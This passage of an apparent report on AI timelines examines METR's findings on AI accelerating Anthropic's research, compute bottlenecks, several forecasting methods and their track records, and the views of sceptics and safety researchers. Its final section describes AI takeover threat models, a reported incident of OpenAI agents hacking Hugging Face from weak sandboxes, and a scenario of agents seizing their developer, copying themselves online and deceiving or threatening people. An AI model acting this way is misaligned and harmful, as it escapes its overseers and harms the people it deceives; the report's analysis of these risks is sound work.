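Mowshowitz gives another answer, arguing that a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview, followed by progress at the old rate, could explain the public models but not the unreleased internal ones. That is a good reply to someone who thinks there was only a jump, but not to nostalgebraist, because reinforcement learning gave OpenAI a lastingly steeper trend as well. A jump followed by faster progress also fits. When dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's graph with a jump at Mythos, the later slope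 was still 1.6 to 1.7 times the old one. dprkay also notes that two of the 11 researchers quoted by METR mentioned hiring, and that another favoured a non-AI factor, which Anthropic redacted.

The two explanations make different predictions. A company can't keep raising the share of its computing power that goes to reinforcement learning, so the essay *METR Time Horizons* predicted a return to slower progress in 2026 or 2027. If Anthropic's pace keeps rising well beyond twice the old rate, late reinforcement learning can't explain it. If the pace stays where it is, both explanations remain possible, since OpenAI's trend also stayed roughly straight after its bend. The objection is strong for late 2025, but public evidence can't yet settle how much of it still applies.

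### The feedback loop

Even if AI is speeding up AI research, the acceleration may not sustain itself. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) says he thinks METR's findings strongly support the claim that AI will soon automate AI research. He thinks they moderately support the separate claim that progress will then keep accelerating until it produces superintelligence.

| Stage | How Davidson changed his view |
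| --- | --- |
| More capable AI supplies more research labour | Much stronger than he had thought |
| More labour produces more total research effort | Stronger, but a shortage of computing power could still limit it |
| More research effort produces more capable AI | A little stronger |

In the third stage, he replies to people who doubt that AI caused the recent speed-up. If extra labour didn't cause it, the same research effort must have produced more progress than expected, as happened with reinforcement learning. So doubters have to raise the estimate for the third stage instead of the first.

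A simple equation shows what the loop needs in order to accelerate. Let S be the level of the software and R the research effort:

dS/dt = S^(1−β) × R^λ

The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps. It is below 1 if, for example, researchers working at the same time duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly improvements become harder to find. If AI does all the research, so that R rises in proportion to S, the percentage growth rate of S is proportional to S^(λ−β). That rate rises as the software improves if λ is greater than β, stays constant if they are equal, and falls if λ is smaller.

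Each time the software doubles, research effort doubles too. If λ is 0.6, this multiplies progress by 2^0.6, or 1.52. If β is 0.4, the next doubling is 2^0.4, or 1.32, times as hard, so growth is about 15% faster than before. If β is 0.8, the next doubling is 1.74 times as hard, so growth is 13% slower. The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months.

| | β = 0.4 (speeds up) | β = 0.8 (slows down) |
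| --- | --- | --- |
| First doubling | 6 months | 6 months |
| Second doubling | 5.2 months | 6.9 months |
| Tenth doubling | 1.7 months | 20.9 months |
| All ten | 2.9 years | 10.1 years |

In the first case, the equation gives an infinite level in less than four years, so it must fail at some point. But a modest difference in β separates an explosion from a long slowdown, and nobody knows β for frontier AI research precisely enough to tell which to expect.

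The current acceleration doesn't show that λ is greater than β. While AI is taking over tasks from people, research effort can rise much faster than the software improves, so progress can speed up even if ideas are quickly becoming harder to find. That boost ends once AI has taken over all the tasks. Davidson thinks the loop may or may not keep accelerating, but expects full automation to make progress two to three times faster even if it doesn't.

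### Computing power for experiments

One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to program, and that they now try far more ideas. But testing an idea for training a better model uses the same scarce chips as everything else, so unless the company adds chips, the extra experiments have to share the ones it already has.

How much this matters depends on how well labour can make up for missing computing power. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from Greenblatt:

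software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45

In this formula, more labour always helps. The two inputs could also be poor substitutes for each other, for example if progress were proportional to 1 ÷ (0.55 ÷ labour + 0.45 ÷ computing power). The table compares the formulas when only labour grows.

| Labour | Progress by Tadepalli's formula | Progress if the inputs are poor substitutes |
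| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 times | 1.5 times | 1.4 times |
| 10 times | 3.5 times | 2.0 times |
| 100 times | 12.6 times | 2.2 times |

In the last column, even unlimited labour would never raise progress above 2.2 times. A tenfold increase in labour produces most of that gain, so a company could double its pace and then speed up very little after that. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well labour and compute substitute for each other, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, but two versions of their model gave different results.

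Davidson argues that the recent doubling at least rules out the strongest bottleneck views, on which extra labour would have made little difference without a matching increase in computing power. Tadepalli weakens that inference by arguing that if AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company had a strong incentive to give them more computing power for experiments too. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but that may not include compute for experiments. Tadepalli calculates that accounting for the extra experiments reduces AI's share of the acceleration to below 50%. AI may still have caused the increase in computing power indirectly, if the company bought more because AI was producing more ideas to test. But the speed-up would then have depended on more chips, and if each round of AI progress needs more chips, the chip supply limits how fast the feedback loop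 can run.

A fixed supply of chips also makes the condition for acceleration stricter. If labour rises with S and combines with fixed computing power as in Tadepalli's formula, research effort rises only as S^0.55, so λ × 0.55 must exceed β. The accelerating case above no longer meets this condition, because 0.6 × 0.55 is 0.33, which is less than the β of 0.4. Better software can partly compensate by reducing the computing power each experiment needs. This works less well for methods whose benefits appear only in very large models, and Davidson thinks such methods may account for much of the progress in algorithms.

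Using AI to do research also takes chips. dprkay estimates from an OpenAI graph that a researcher at the 90th percentile was using $7,500 of AI output a day by mid-August, twice as much as five weeks earlier. Over 250 working days, that comes to almost $1.9 million at list prices, though it may cost the company far less.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is the best current evidence against an early limit, because METR saw Anthropic's internal figures, but the company redacted the details.

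### Research judgement and physical understanding

The loop could also stall because AI is bad at choosing what to investigate. Bot Mutiny reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". This fits the poor results on research design at Epoch AI and METR. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples, and notes that many observers think agents have so far picked only the low-hanging fruit.

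Even a small task that AI doesn't speed up limits how much faster a researcher can work. Suppose choosing experiments takes a tenth of a researcher's time and AI doesn't speed it up. Even if everything else became instantaneous, the researcher would be only ten times as fast. If the staff's figure of 12 times is roughly right, either choosing experiments takes less than about a tenth of their time, or AI is already helping with it.

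Judgement is also hard to train. The Attack Surface points out that no answer key shows in advance which hypotheses will prove promising, and that even experienced people can't reliably pick the most important ideas. An AI with mediocre judgement might therefore compensate by testing many more ideas, but only if it has enough computing power. AI companies also have records of past experiments and their results, which might help train a model to judge new ones. So poor judgement looks more likely to slow the loop than to stop it, though a field that needed a rare new idea could still be stuck for years.

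Poor physical understanding is less likely to slow AI research itself. AI researchers write code, run experiments on computers and interpret the results, none of which requires handling objects or predicting how they will move. If LeCun is right that human-level AI needs a different kind of world model, automated researchers could try to design one. They might then need recordings of robots handling real objects, which take time to collect however fast the researchers think.

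The physical world matters more for the supply of chips. If software improvements can keep AI speeding up AI research on existing computers, AI could become superintelligent before it can do much manual work. If they can't, further acceleration will depend on chip factories, power stations and data centres, which people have to build until robots can.

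## Forecasts of superintelligence and how earlier forecasts turned out

Forecasters of superintelligence have to judge how long the measured trends will last and how much AI will speed up its own development. Some build these judgements into a model that calculates a date. Others survey large numbers of AI researchers or question a standing panel every few months. The dates they gave in 2026 range from 2027 to the middle of the century, and their different definitions of the milestone explain only part of the spread.

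### How the AI Futures Model produces a date

The AI Futures Project publishes the most detailed forecasts. Its scenario *AI 2027*, from April 2025, describes AI taking over all the coding at a leading company early in 2027 and becoming superintelligent by the end of that year. Since December 2025 the group has used the AI Futures Model, which centers on "effective compute", the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the software. The forecasters estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder would need. The model then simulates how fast effective compute grows, including any extra growth from AI's own research, and continues to later milestones.

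Nobody knows how much an Automated Coder needs, so the first version of the model based the estimate on METR's time horizons. The forecaster chooses the horizon an Automated Coder would have and how long horizons take to double. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of its forecasters, shortened the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 because new models had kept to the faster recent trend. He also cut the required 80% horizon from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

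A simplified version of the calculation shows what these choices do. In April 2026 the best 80% horizon was about 1.5 hours, and a working year is about 2,000 hours:

log₂(2,000 ÷ 1.5) × 4 months = 10.4 × 4 months ≈ 42 months

That would put the Automated Coder in autumn 2029, and Kokotajlo's earlier choices would have put it two years later. But his median at the time was mid-2028, so his forecast also relied on progress speeding up.

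The required horizon is little more than a guess. Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), by a forecaster at METR, argues that most software projects lasting many months are bundles of tasks that take a few weeks each. If AI managers could divide up such projects well, agents that reliably finish 80-hour tasks might handle projects of any size. The same calculation gives early 2028 if the required horizon is 80 hours instead of 2,000. The forecaster doubts that dividing projects would fully work, because splitting a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months.

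In August the group added a method it prefers. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, start from "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so they assume that the amount above 1 doubles at regular intervals:

time needed = doubling time × log₂((uplift required − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1))

Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a required uplift of 20. These estimates imply 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. The table shows how the result changes when one of the three numbers changes.

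| Change to Kokotajlo's estimates | Automated Coder arrives |
| --- | --- |
| None | May 2028 |
| Uplift now is 1.04, roughly his lower bound | April 2030 |
| Uplift now is 4, the average in a survey of Anthropic's staff | September 2027 |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| Uplift required is 32, as in the full model | September 2028 |

These dates span less than three years, so the method is steadier than one based on time horizons. But its inputs depend on self-reports and judgment. Anthropic's staff reported that their uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which implies a doubling time of about two months. The forecasters lengthened this to 3.5 months because the newest model was above the company's long-term trend. Kokotajlo then settled on 5 months, partly in deference to colleagues who sensed that the true figure was longer. The staff's reports would distort the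 doubling time if their enthusiasm grew over the period, but not if they exaggerated to the same degree throughout.

A third method, based on AI companies' revenue, gave a similar date. Lifland and colleagues find the agreement somewhat encouraging, but it is weaker evidence because the same people chose the inputs for all three methods.

### Five rounds of forecasts

The group's headline dates are easy to misread because they refer to different milestones, which the table lists separately. All the dates are medians except those in the last two rows.

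| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Others in the group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 2025 | "Intelligence explosion" | 2028 | Later in the 2020s or early 2030s |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Lifland: early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Lifland: mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | Halstead: January 2029; Lifland: January 2030 |
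| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | End of 2028 | – |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 | Likely in 2027 |
| November 2026 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 35% to 65% chance before 2028 (whole group) | |

Even in April 2025, no one on the AI 2027 team had a median forecast of 2027. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by one of the scenario's co-authors, explains that Kokotajlo's median had slipped to 2028 during the writing, though he still thought 2027 was the most likely single year. It suggests reading the scenario as faster than about 80% of the possibilities.

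The medians also don't show how uncertain the forecasters are. In August, Kokotajlo gave the Automated Coder a 90% chance of arriving by April 2030. Brendan Halstead's date for the same probability was January 2050, and Eli Lifland's was October 2070. All three had the same model and largely the same evidence, so a single date from the model would omit most of their disagreement.

### How much the November forecast depends on METR's report

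The change between August and November was the largest so far. A company that can replace its researchers can also replace its programmers, so in August Lifland's median for the Superhuman AI Researcher can't have been earlier than January 2030. Twelve weeks later he thought it would probably arrive in 2027. Lifland and colleagues say the biggest reason for the change was METR's finding that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI.

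They convert this into a 1.7-times speed-up due to AI alone, which is about 2^0.8. They put this at five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. They then use several methods to estimate when the Superhuman AI Researcher will arrive.

| Method | Date |
| --- | --- |
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing what to investigate | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
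| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the extra speed-up that comes with each point on Epoch AI's index | July or December 2027 |
| Run the AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The methods are not fully independent, because several use Anthropic's own figures or METR's study of the company. The last method is the most fragile, because it keeps only the simulations that match METR's figure for the speed-up. Those simulations are the most extreme ones, since in August even Kokotajlo's version of the model gave less than a 4% chance of so large a speed-up by November. The method also trusts METR's figure completely, although METR would not be surprised if Anthropic's overall pace were only 1.3 times the old one.

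Suppose that METR would report a speed-up this large 80% of the time if it were real, and 15% of the time if it were not. Starting from a 4% chance, the report would raise the probability that it is real only to about 18%:

(0.04 × 0.80) ÷ (0.04 × 0.80 + 0.96 × 0.15) ≈ 0.18

The 80% and 15% are invented, but they show why a surprising measurement should also raise doubts about the measurement itself. The forecasters could answer that the 4% was too low because it came from a faulty model. They do think the model was wrong somewhere, but they looked for the fault and reached no firm conclusion. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May 2026, the model's dates moved later.

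The first row of the table is the better argument for 2027 because it doesn't require the pace to increase further. The recent acceleration has to last, but it matters little whether AI caused it. Research taste also has to keep improving along with everything else, and it was among the models' weakest skills in tests by Epoch AI and METR.

All these dates assume that nobody substantially slows development on purpose. The forecasters want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, so they hope their forecast won't come true.

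### Surveys of AI researchers

Surveys avoid relying on a few people's choices, but the answers depend heavily on the wording of the questions. AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, asks some of them when they expect "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asks others when they expect "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could be built to do any occupation's work better and more cheaply than human workers.

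In the 2023 survey, respondents' combined answers put the chance of high-level machine intelligence at 10% by 2027 and 50% by 2047. The 50% date for full automation of labour was 2116. A year earlier, the two 50% dates had been 2060 and 2164. High-level machine intelligence means that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Since occupations consist of tasks, such machines could also do every occupation. Full automation of labour should therefore be possible no later than high-level machine intelligence, but the 2023 answers put it 69 years later.

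In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) explain the gap by saying that full automation also requires economic deployment. The definition doesn't support that, because it is about what machines *could* do. It seems more likely that the word "occupation" makes people think of surgeons and judges, while "task" makes them think of something smaller. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues also report that how a question is asked can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years, even when the definition stays the same. AI Impacts tests for this by asking some people for the probability by a given year, and others for the year when the probability will reach a given level.

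The survey's methods are otherwise fairly good. According to its *FAQ*, AI Impacts wrote to around 20,000 people who had published at six leading venues, didn't mention risk in the invitation, and paid participants. It received 2,778 replies, a response rate of about 15%. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were less likely to reply and tended to expect high-level machine intelligence sooner, so a more representative sample might have given a slightly earlier date. AI Impacts sees little reason to think such forecasts are highly reliable and recommends treating them as rough estimates.

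The bigger problem with the 2023 figures is now their age. The journal version came out only in October 2025, and people still quote 2047 as what researchers think, although the researchers gave that answer before reasoning models existed. AI Impacts ran another survey, of over 1,000 researchers, in December 2024. The answer to its best-known question so far, about mathematics, was wrong by almost three decades, as described below. The newest survey of AI researchers covers policy as much as prediction. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of those questioned want to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI. That is a sign of unease, but someone can favour slowing down without expecting superintelligence soon.

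### Panels and forecasting sites

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting world events. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's answers from April and May 2026. For the panel, artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a system on sale to the public that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as the human labour.

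The Institute asked how likely it was that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and in what year this would happen if it did. The median expert gave an 80% chance and, assuming it happens, a 25% chance that it happens by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance and, assuming it happens, a 50% chance that it happens by 2047.

News reports tend to shorten such a result to "experts expect AGI by 2050", which overstates it. If there is an 80% chance that AGI ever arrives, and a 50% chance that it arrives by 2050 if it arrives at all, the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is 40%. The overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057. This calculation is approximate because the median answers to two questions don't combine exactly.

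The panel's definition requires less skill than Top-Expert-Dominating AI, because the AI has to match a very good professional in each field rather than the best one. So a stricter skill requirement doesn't explain the gap between the panel's forecast of 2050 and the AI Futures Project's 35% to 65% chance before 2028. The limit on cost and the wait for a majority to agree might add a few years, but are very unlikely to add twenty.

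The panel's short-term forecasts show more directly where the two groups disagree. When the survey opened, the longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. That is one doubling about every seven months, which matches the average rate since 2019 but is slower than the recent rate. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. The median expert also expected models to take until 2030 to reach eight hours. Doubling every seven months would get them there by the autumn of 2027, so the experts were expecting the trend to slow down at a time when it was speeding up.

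Wording affects panels' forecasts too. *Introducing LEAP*, the announcement of the panel's first results, reports that experts on average gave a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, in which AI outcompetes any human software engineer and shortens years of research to days or weeks. That is hard to reconcile with the panel's later answers, which imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. Averages are more sensitive than medians to a few people who expect very fast progress, which might explain some of the difference. A commenter on the announcement argued that it had misreported the answers to the question about rapid progress.

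Volunteers on Metaculus, a website for forecasting on questions with written criteria, give much earlier dates than the panel. Sarma and colleagues report that the site's forecasts for "weak" and "strong" versions of AGI have moved from about 50 years away to about five years from 2025, including where the criteria require robotics. These questions list particular tests that a company can aim to pass, whereas performing well in every desk job is a vaguer and broader requirement. Volunteers also choose which questions to answer, so people who expect AGI soon may be overrepresented.

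### What forecasters got wrong

Forecasts of superintelligence can't be checked yet, but many forecasts of the AI progress leading up to it can. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months generally took six to 18 months.

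The table lists some of the forecasts Todd discusses alongside others from a survey taken around the start of 2025. LiveCodeBench Pro and SWE-bench Verified test programming, and OSWorld tests simple computer use.

| Forecast | Who made it | Expected | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Todd | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, end of 2026 | Todd | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
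| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | Over 1,000 AI researchers | About 2054 | 2026 |
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 2025 survey | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld, end of 2025 | 2025 survey | 60% | 72.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | 2025 survey | 88% | 81% |

Todd expected faster progress than most of the panel, so his forecasts missed by less. He gives two reasons for his misses. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the previous year's faster trend would last, so he often forecast a rate halfway between the old one and the new one. He also hadn't fully appreciated that when a low score doubles from 2% to 4%, a later step of the same size may take it from 10% to 20%, rather than to 12%.

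The timing of Todd's exercise slightly favours his conclusion. By October, year-end forecasts that were too low had often been exceeded already, while those that seemed too high still had two months to come true. One of the latter was Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies, which he says may prove too optimistic. But two months can't explain the errors in mathematics, where researchers in December 2024 expected to wait about 30 years for a result that took less than two years.

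The 2025 survey is better evidence against the claim that almost everyone underestimated AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* judges the median forecasts mostly pretty good, except on one cybersecurity test, where they were 20 percentage points too low. On SWE-bench Verified, the forecasters expected too much progress. On FrontierMath, they expected a score of 40% by the end of 2025, while Todd, later in 2025, expected only 32% by the end of 2026. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the forecasters' median date for AI that beats people at every cognitive task was 2030. So a group that expected such AI early did fairly well, though it also underestimated the AI companies' revenue by about half.

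Even specialists' forecasts quickly became outdated. On 14 January 2026, the METR forecaster who writes Planned Obsolescence predicted that the longest 50% time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a likely range of 15 to 40 hours. In February, METR already estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and the forecaster raised the year-end guess to over 100 hours.

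### Grading *AI 2027*

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the pace of real events with the schedule in the *AI 2027* scenario. On the scenario's measurable predictions, events moved at about 65% of the scheduled pace. That figure rose to about 75% with data up to July 2026, and in August their group put the overall pace at 70% to 90%.

The result depends on how the predictions are averaged. Grouping them by category gives 58% to 66%, while treating each prediction separately gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Individual results varied. OpenAI's revenue reached about $20 billion a year, slightly above the scenario's $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion about four months late. The scenario predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, when the best actual score was 74.5%. Time horizons were growing at 104% of the predicted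 pace when compared with the curve the group's model should have produced, and at 66% when compared with the mistaken curve the group had published.

In the scenario, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, the 21 and 33 months become 32 and 51, which moves the period to between late 2027 and mid-2029. At 75%, the period runs from August 2027 to December 2028. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the authors moved the 65% estimate to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

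This assumes that the rest of the scenario will unfold at the same pace as the part already graded. Second Thoughts, a blog on AI, objected that the 65% mostly reflected benchmarks and data centres. The graders estimated that AI's contribution to research was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted for that point. The jump to superintelligence depends more on this contribution than on anything else. One of the graders replied that revenue, which is closer to real usefulness, had since exceeded the scenario's forecast. Todd's figures support this. *AI 2027* predicted that the largest AI company would have revenue of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's was around $65 billion.

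Nine months after the grading, the same group calculated that AI's acceleration of research was five months ahead of the scenario. AI's contribution may have grown that fast, since Anthropic's strongest models were released between the two estimates. But the estimates also rest on different evidence, and the first partly reflects a lower view of how much AI was helping in early 2025. The forecast depends most on this acceleration, which forecasters have measured less consistently than the forecast's other quantities.

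### From benchmarks to superintelligence

A good record of forecasting benchmark results shows that someone can judge whether a trend will last another year or two. To forecast when superintelligence will arrive, they must also judge what point on the trend corresponds to it and whether AI research will keep accelerating once AI does most of it. No past forecast tests either judgement. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses, and add that people in the same organisation often reach very different conclusions from the same data.

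Revenue is an even less direct guide. A company can earn more by selling its models' existing abilities to more customers, without the models getting any better at choosing experiments. A forecaster could also have been right about the economy but badly wrong about mathematics. Todd notes that he and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on economic output or employment by now.

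The errors are still informative because so many of them are in the same direction. The Institute's experts gave late dates for AGI and also expected time horizons to grow more slowly than they actually did. If progress were twice as fast as they assume, the 24 years from 2026 to their middle date of 2050 would shrink to 12, moving the date to 2038. This correction is crude. Researchers were wrong about mathematics by a factor of about 15, but proofs are unusually easy to check, and the same correction wouldn't be justified for work where models have improved less.

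The November forecast can be tested directly at the end of 2027. If no leading company can do without its human researchers by then, and nobody has deliberately slowed development, all the forecasters will have been wrong about something they considered likely. The absence of Top-Expert-Dominating AI would be much weaker evidence against the forecast, since the lower end of their range gives such AI only a 35% chance of existing by then.

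## What sceptics and safety researchers conclude

Prominent AI researchers know most of this evidence and still draw opposite conclusions from it. Opinions based on the same METR study aren't independent evidence, but the researchers' reasons show which steps between the findings and superintelligence are in dispute. Credentials can't settle the matter, since Yann LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, yet LeCun is the only one of them who isn't deeply concerned about the risks, according to *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026).

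### What the sceptics deny

The people usually called AI sceptics make quite different claims, and different results would count against them.

| Who | Main claim | What would count against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yann LeCun | Language models can't lead to human-level intelligence | A system built mainly on text prediction learns new physical tasks as easily as people do |
| Gary Marcus | Current AI reasons unreliably and lacks proper world models | Such systems reliably complete long, unfamiliar projects without expert guidance |
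| Melanie Mitchell and Subbarao Kambhampati | The systems work, but the usual explanation is unproven | Experiments show that the written steps describe how models reach their answers |
| Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor | AI is a normal technology that will take decades to change society | New abilities transform whole industries within a year or two |

LeCun makes the most sweeping claim. IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026), a Chinese news report from late November, quotes him as saying that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI. He again supported this by comparing a model's training text with what a child sees. He doesn't deny the recent results in mathematics and programming. IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026) reports that in Seoul in October he attributed such successes to the predictable sequences in these subjects. Although "predictable" is an odd word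 for a proof that mathematicians had failed to find for 167 years, a proof does follow exact rules, and there is no list of allowed moves for predicting how a cup will slide.

LeCun made a more testable prediction in a January 2022 podcast, when he said that no language model, however powerful, would learn from text that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Later chatbots answered such questions correctly, so text holds more information about physics than he thought, though this doesn't show that a chatbot could control a hand. LeCun has a financial interest in being right, because AMI Labs raised $1 billion to build his alternative, according to Dina.

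Marcus, a cognitive scientist, wrote the article that called Apple's puzzle results a knockout blow. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, calls the proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but argues that AI couldn't have found it without extensive guidance from Alpöge. That is a fair account of the Riemann proof, but it doesn't show that AI always needs such guidance, since OpenAI's model disproved the unit distance conjecture in one attempt without it. Marcus's 2022 essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* now looks badly wrong about mathematics and programming, but it looks better on reliability, because unreliability still keeps models from doing the work of Epoch AI's staff.

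Mitchell and Kambhampati mainly want a better explanation of how AI systems work. Mitchell's summary for Quanta Magazine began with "It works", and Kambhampati said that "a fake theory is worse than admitting that we don't have a theory". Their doubts are little help in predicting when superintelligence will arrive, because a system could become superhuman before anyone can explain it. They are more relevant to whether to trust a model's answers when nobody can check them, and many safety researchers would agree.

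### AI as a normal technology

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into useful products, and changing how people and organisations work. The last is usually the slowest. Factories had electric motors for decades before they gained much from them, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and production lines. Hospitals and banks also have to satisfy regulators before they let AI make decisions where errors could do serious harm. On this view, even a sudden jump in AI's abilities changes society gradually, which leaves time to notice problems and respond.

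They also doubt that AI will greatly outperform skilled teams at tasks such as forecasting political events, where they think the main limit is the world's unpredictability. This claim about ability conflicts more directly with forecasts of superintelligence than the argument about slow adoption does.

*The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) divides the belief in imminent superintelligence into three claims: AI will soon automate AI research, this will quickly produce superintelligence, and superintelligence will then transform the world very fast. Slow adoption is mainly an objection to the third claim, and the lack of large effects on employment or output so far is consistent with that objection. It is a much weaker objection to the first, because an AI company can start using its own model as soon as the model is ready. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming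 for AI development*, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2026) cites Anthropic's report that Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research work in August, up from under 1% in February.

### Danger without understanding

Safety researchers mostly avoid the question of whether AI "really" understands anything. A chess program can beat someone whether or not it understands chess, and they think the same could be true of an AI competing for control of a company or a country. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares work, gives one version of this argument in *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025).

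1. AI progress won't stop at the human level. In the game of Go, programs went in about a year from never beating the weakest professionals in a match to never losing to the strongest.
2. A system that can complete long, difficult projects will behave as if it has goals. It will plan, get round obstacles and try again when something fails.
3. Developers can't yet choose those goals precisely, so a superintelligence is very likely to pursue the wrong ones.
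4. If it is also far more capable than people, their attempts to stop it will be obstacles that it can overcome.

The argument depends heavily on ability, though it includes no claim about understanding. Evidence that models lose track of long tasks or misjudge what matters is therefore relevant, since a system with those faults might also bungle a takeover. The third step is also open to dispute. Today's models mostly seem well behaved, but people disagree about how well this predicts the behaviour of much stronger ones.

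Those who accept the argument give very different odds. Bensinger and colleagues expect human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's. They note that Hinton has put the risk at 10% over 20 years and, another time, at more than 50%, which shows how imprecise such estimates are. In November 2026, according to Forbes Australia, he said that superintelligence is closer than expected and that we don't know how to control it. Bengio has founded a non-profit, LawZero, to develop AI without goals of its own, which would remove the argument's second step.

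Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI on human feedback, opened the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that month by calling an AI takeover a high risk within three years. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he put the risk over the next year nearer to 10% than to 1%. He gave about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers don't slow down. The takeover estimate allows for some slowing, so dividing one figure by the other would be a mistake. He would put the takeover risk significantly higher if developers raced ahead without precautions.

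Christiano sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and its safety committee, though Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that he was speaking as a private citizen. He wants AI developers to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect the algorithms from theft. Such a pause would be costly for OpenAI, so his warning is harder to dismiss as marketing, although people who work on AI safety also gain influence when others take the danger seriously.

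LeCun has "zero concerns" about recent incidents, including one in July in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He told Forlini that the agents did exactly what people had asked, in badly designed sandboxes (environments meant to contain them). He may be right that better sandboxes would have prevented it. But an agent that breaks into another company's computers while following instructions is an example of what safety researchers fear, since they think AI could do harm without malice. Christiano also thinks the companies' security is poor. He and LeCun disagree about whether ordinary engineering will fix the problem in time, and whether the fixes would still work against a much more capable system.

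An AI takeover wouldn't necessarily require robots. *Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) describes a scenario from Christiano in which AI agents gain control of the company that built them, copy themselves across the internet and then overthrow the government. The agents could pay, deceive or threaten people to do physical work. They would still need people to run power stations and replace chips, which might delay the worst outcomes but would not stop people from losing control.

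### Who changed their minds in 2026

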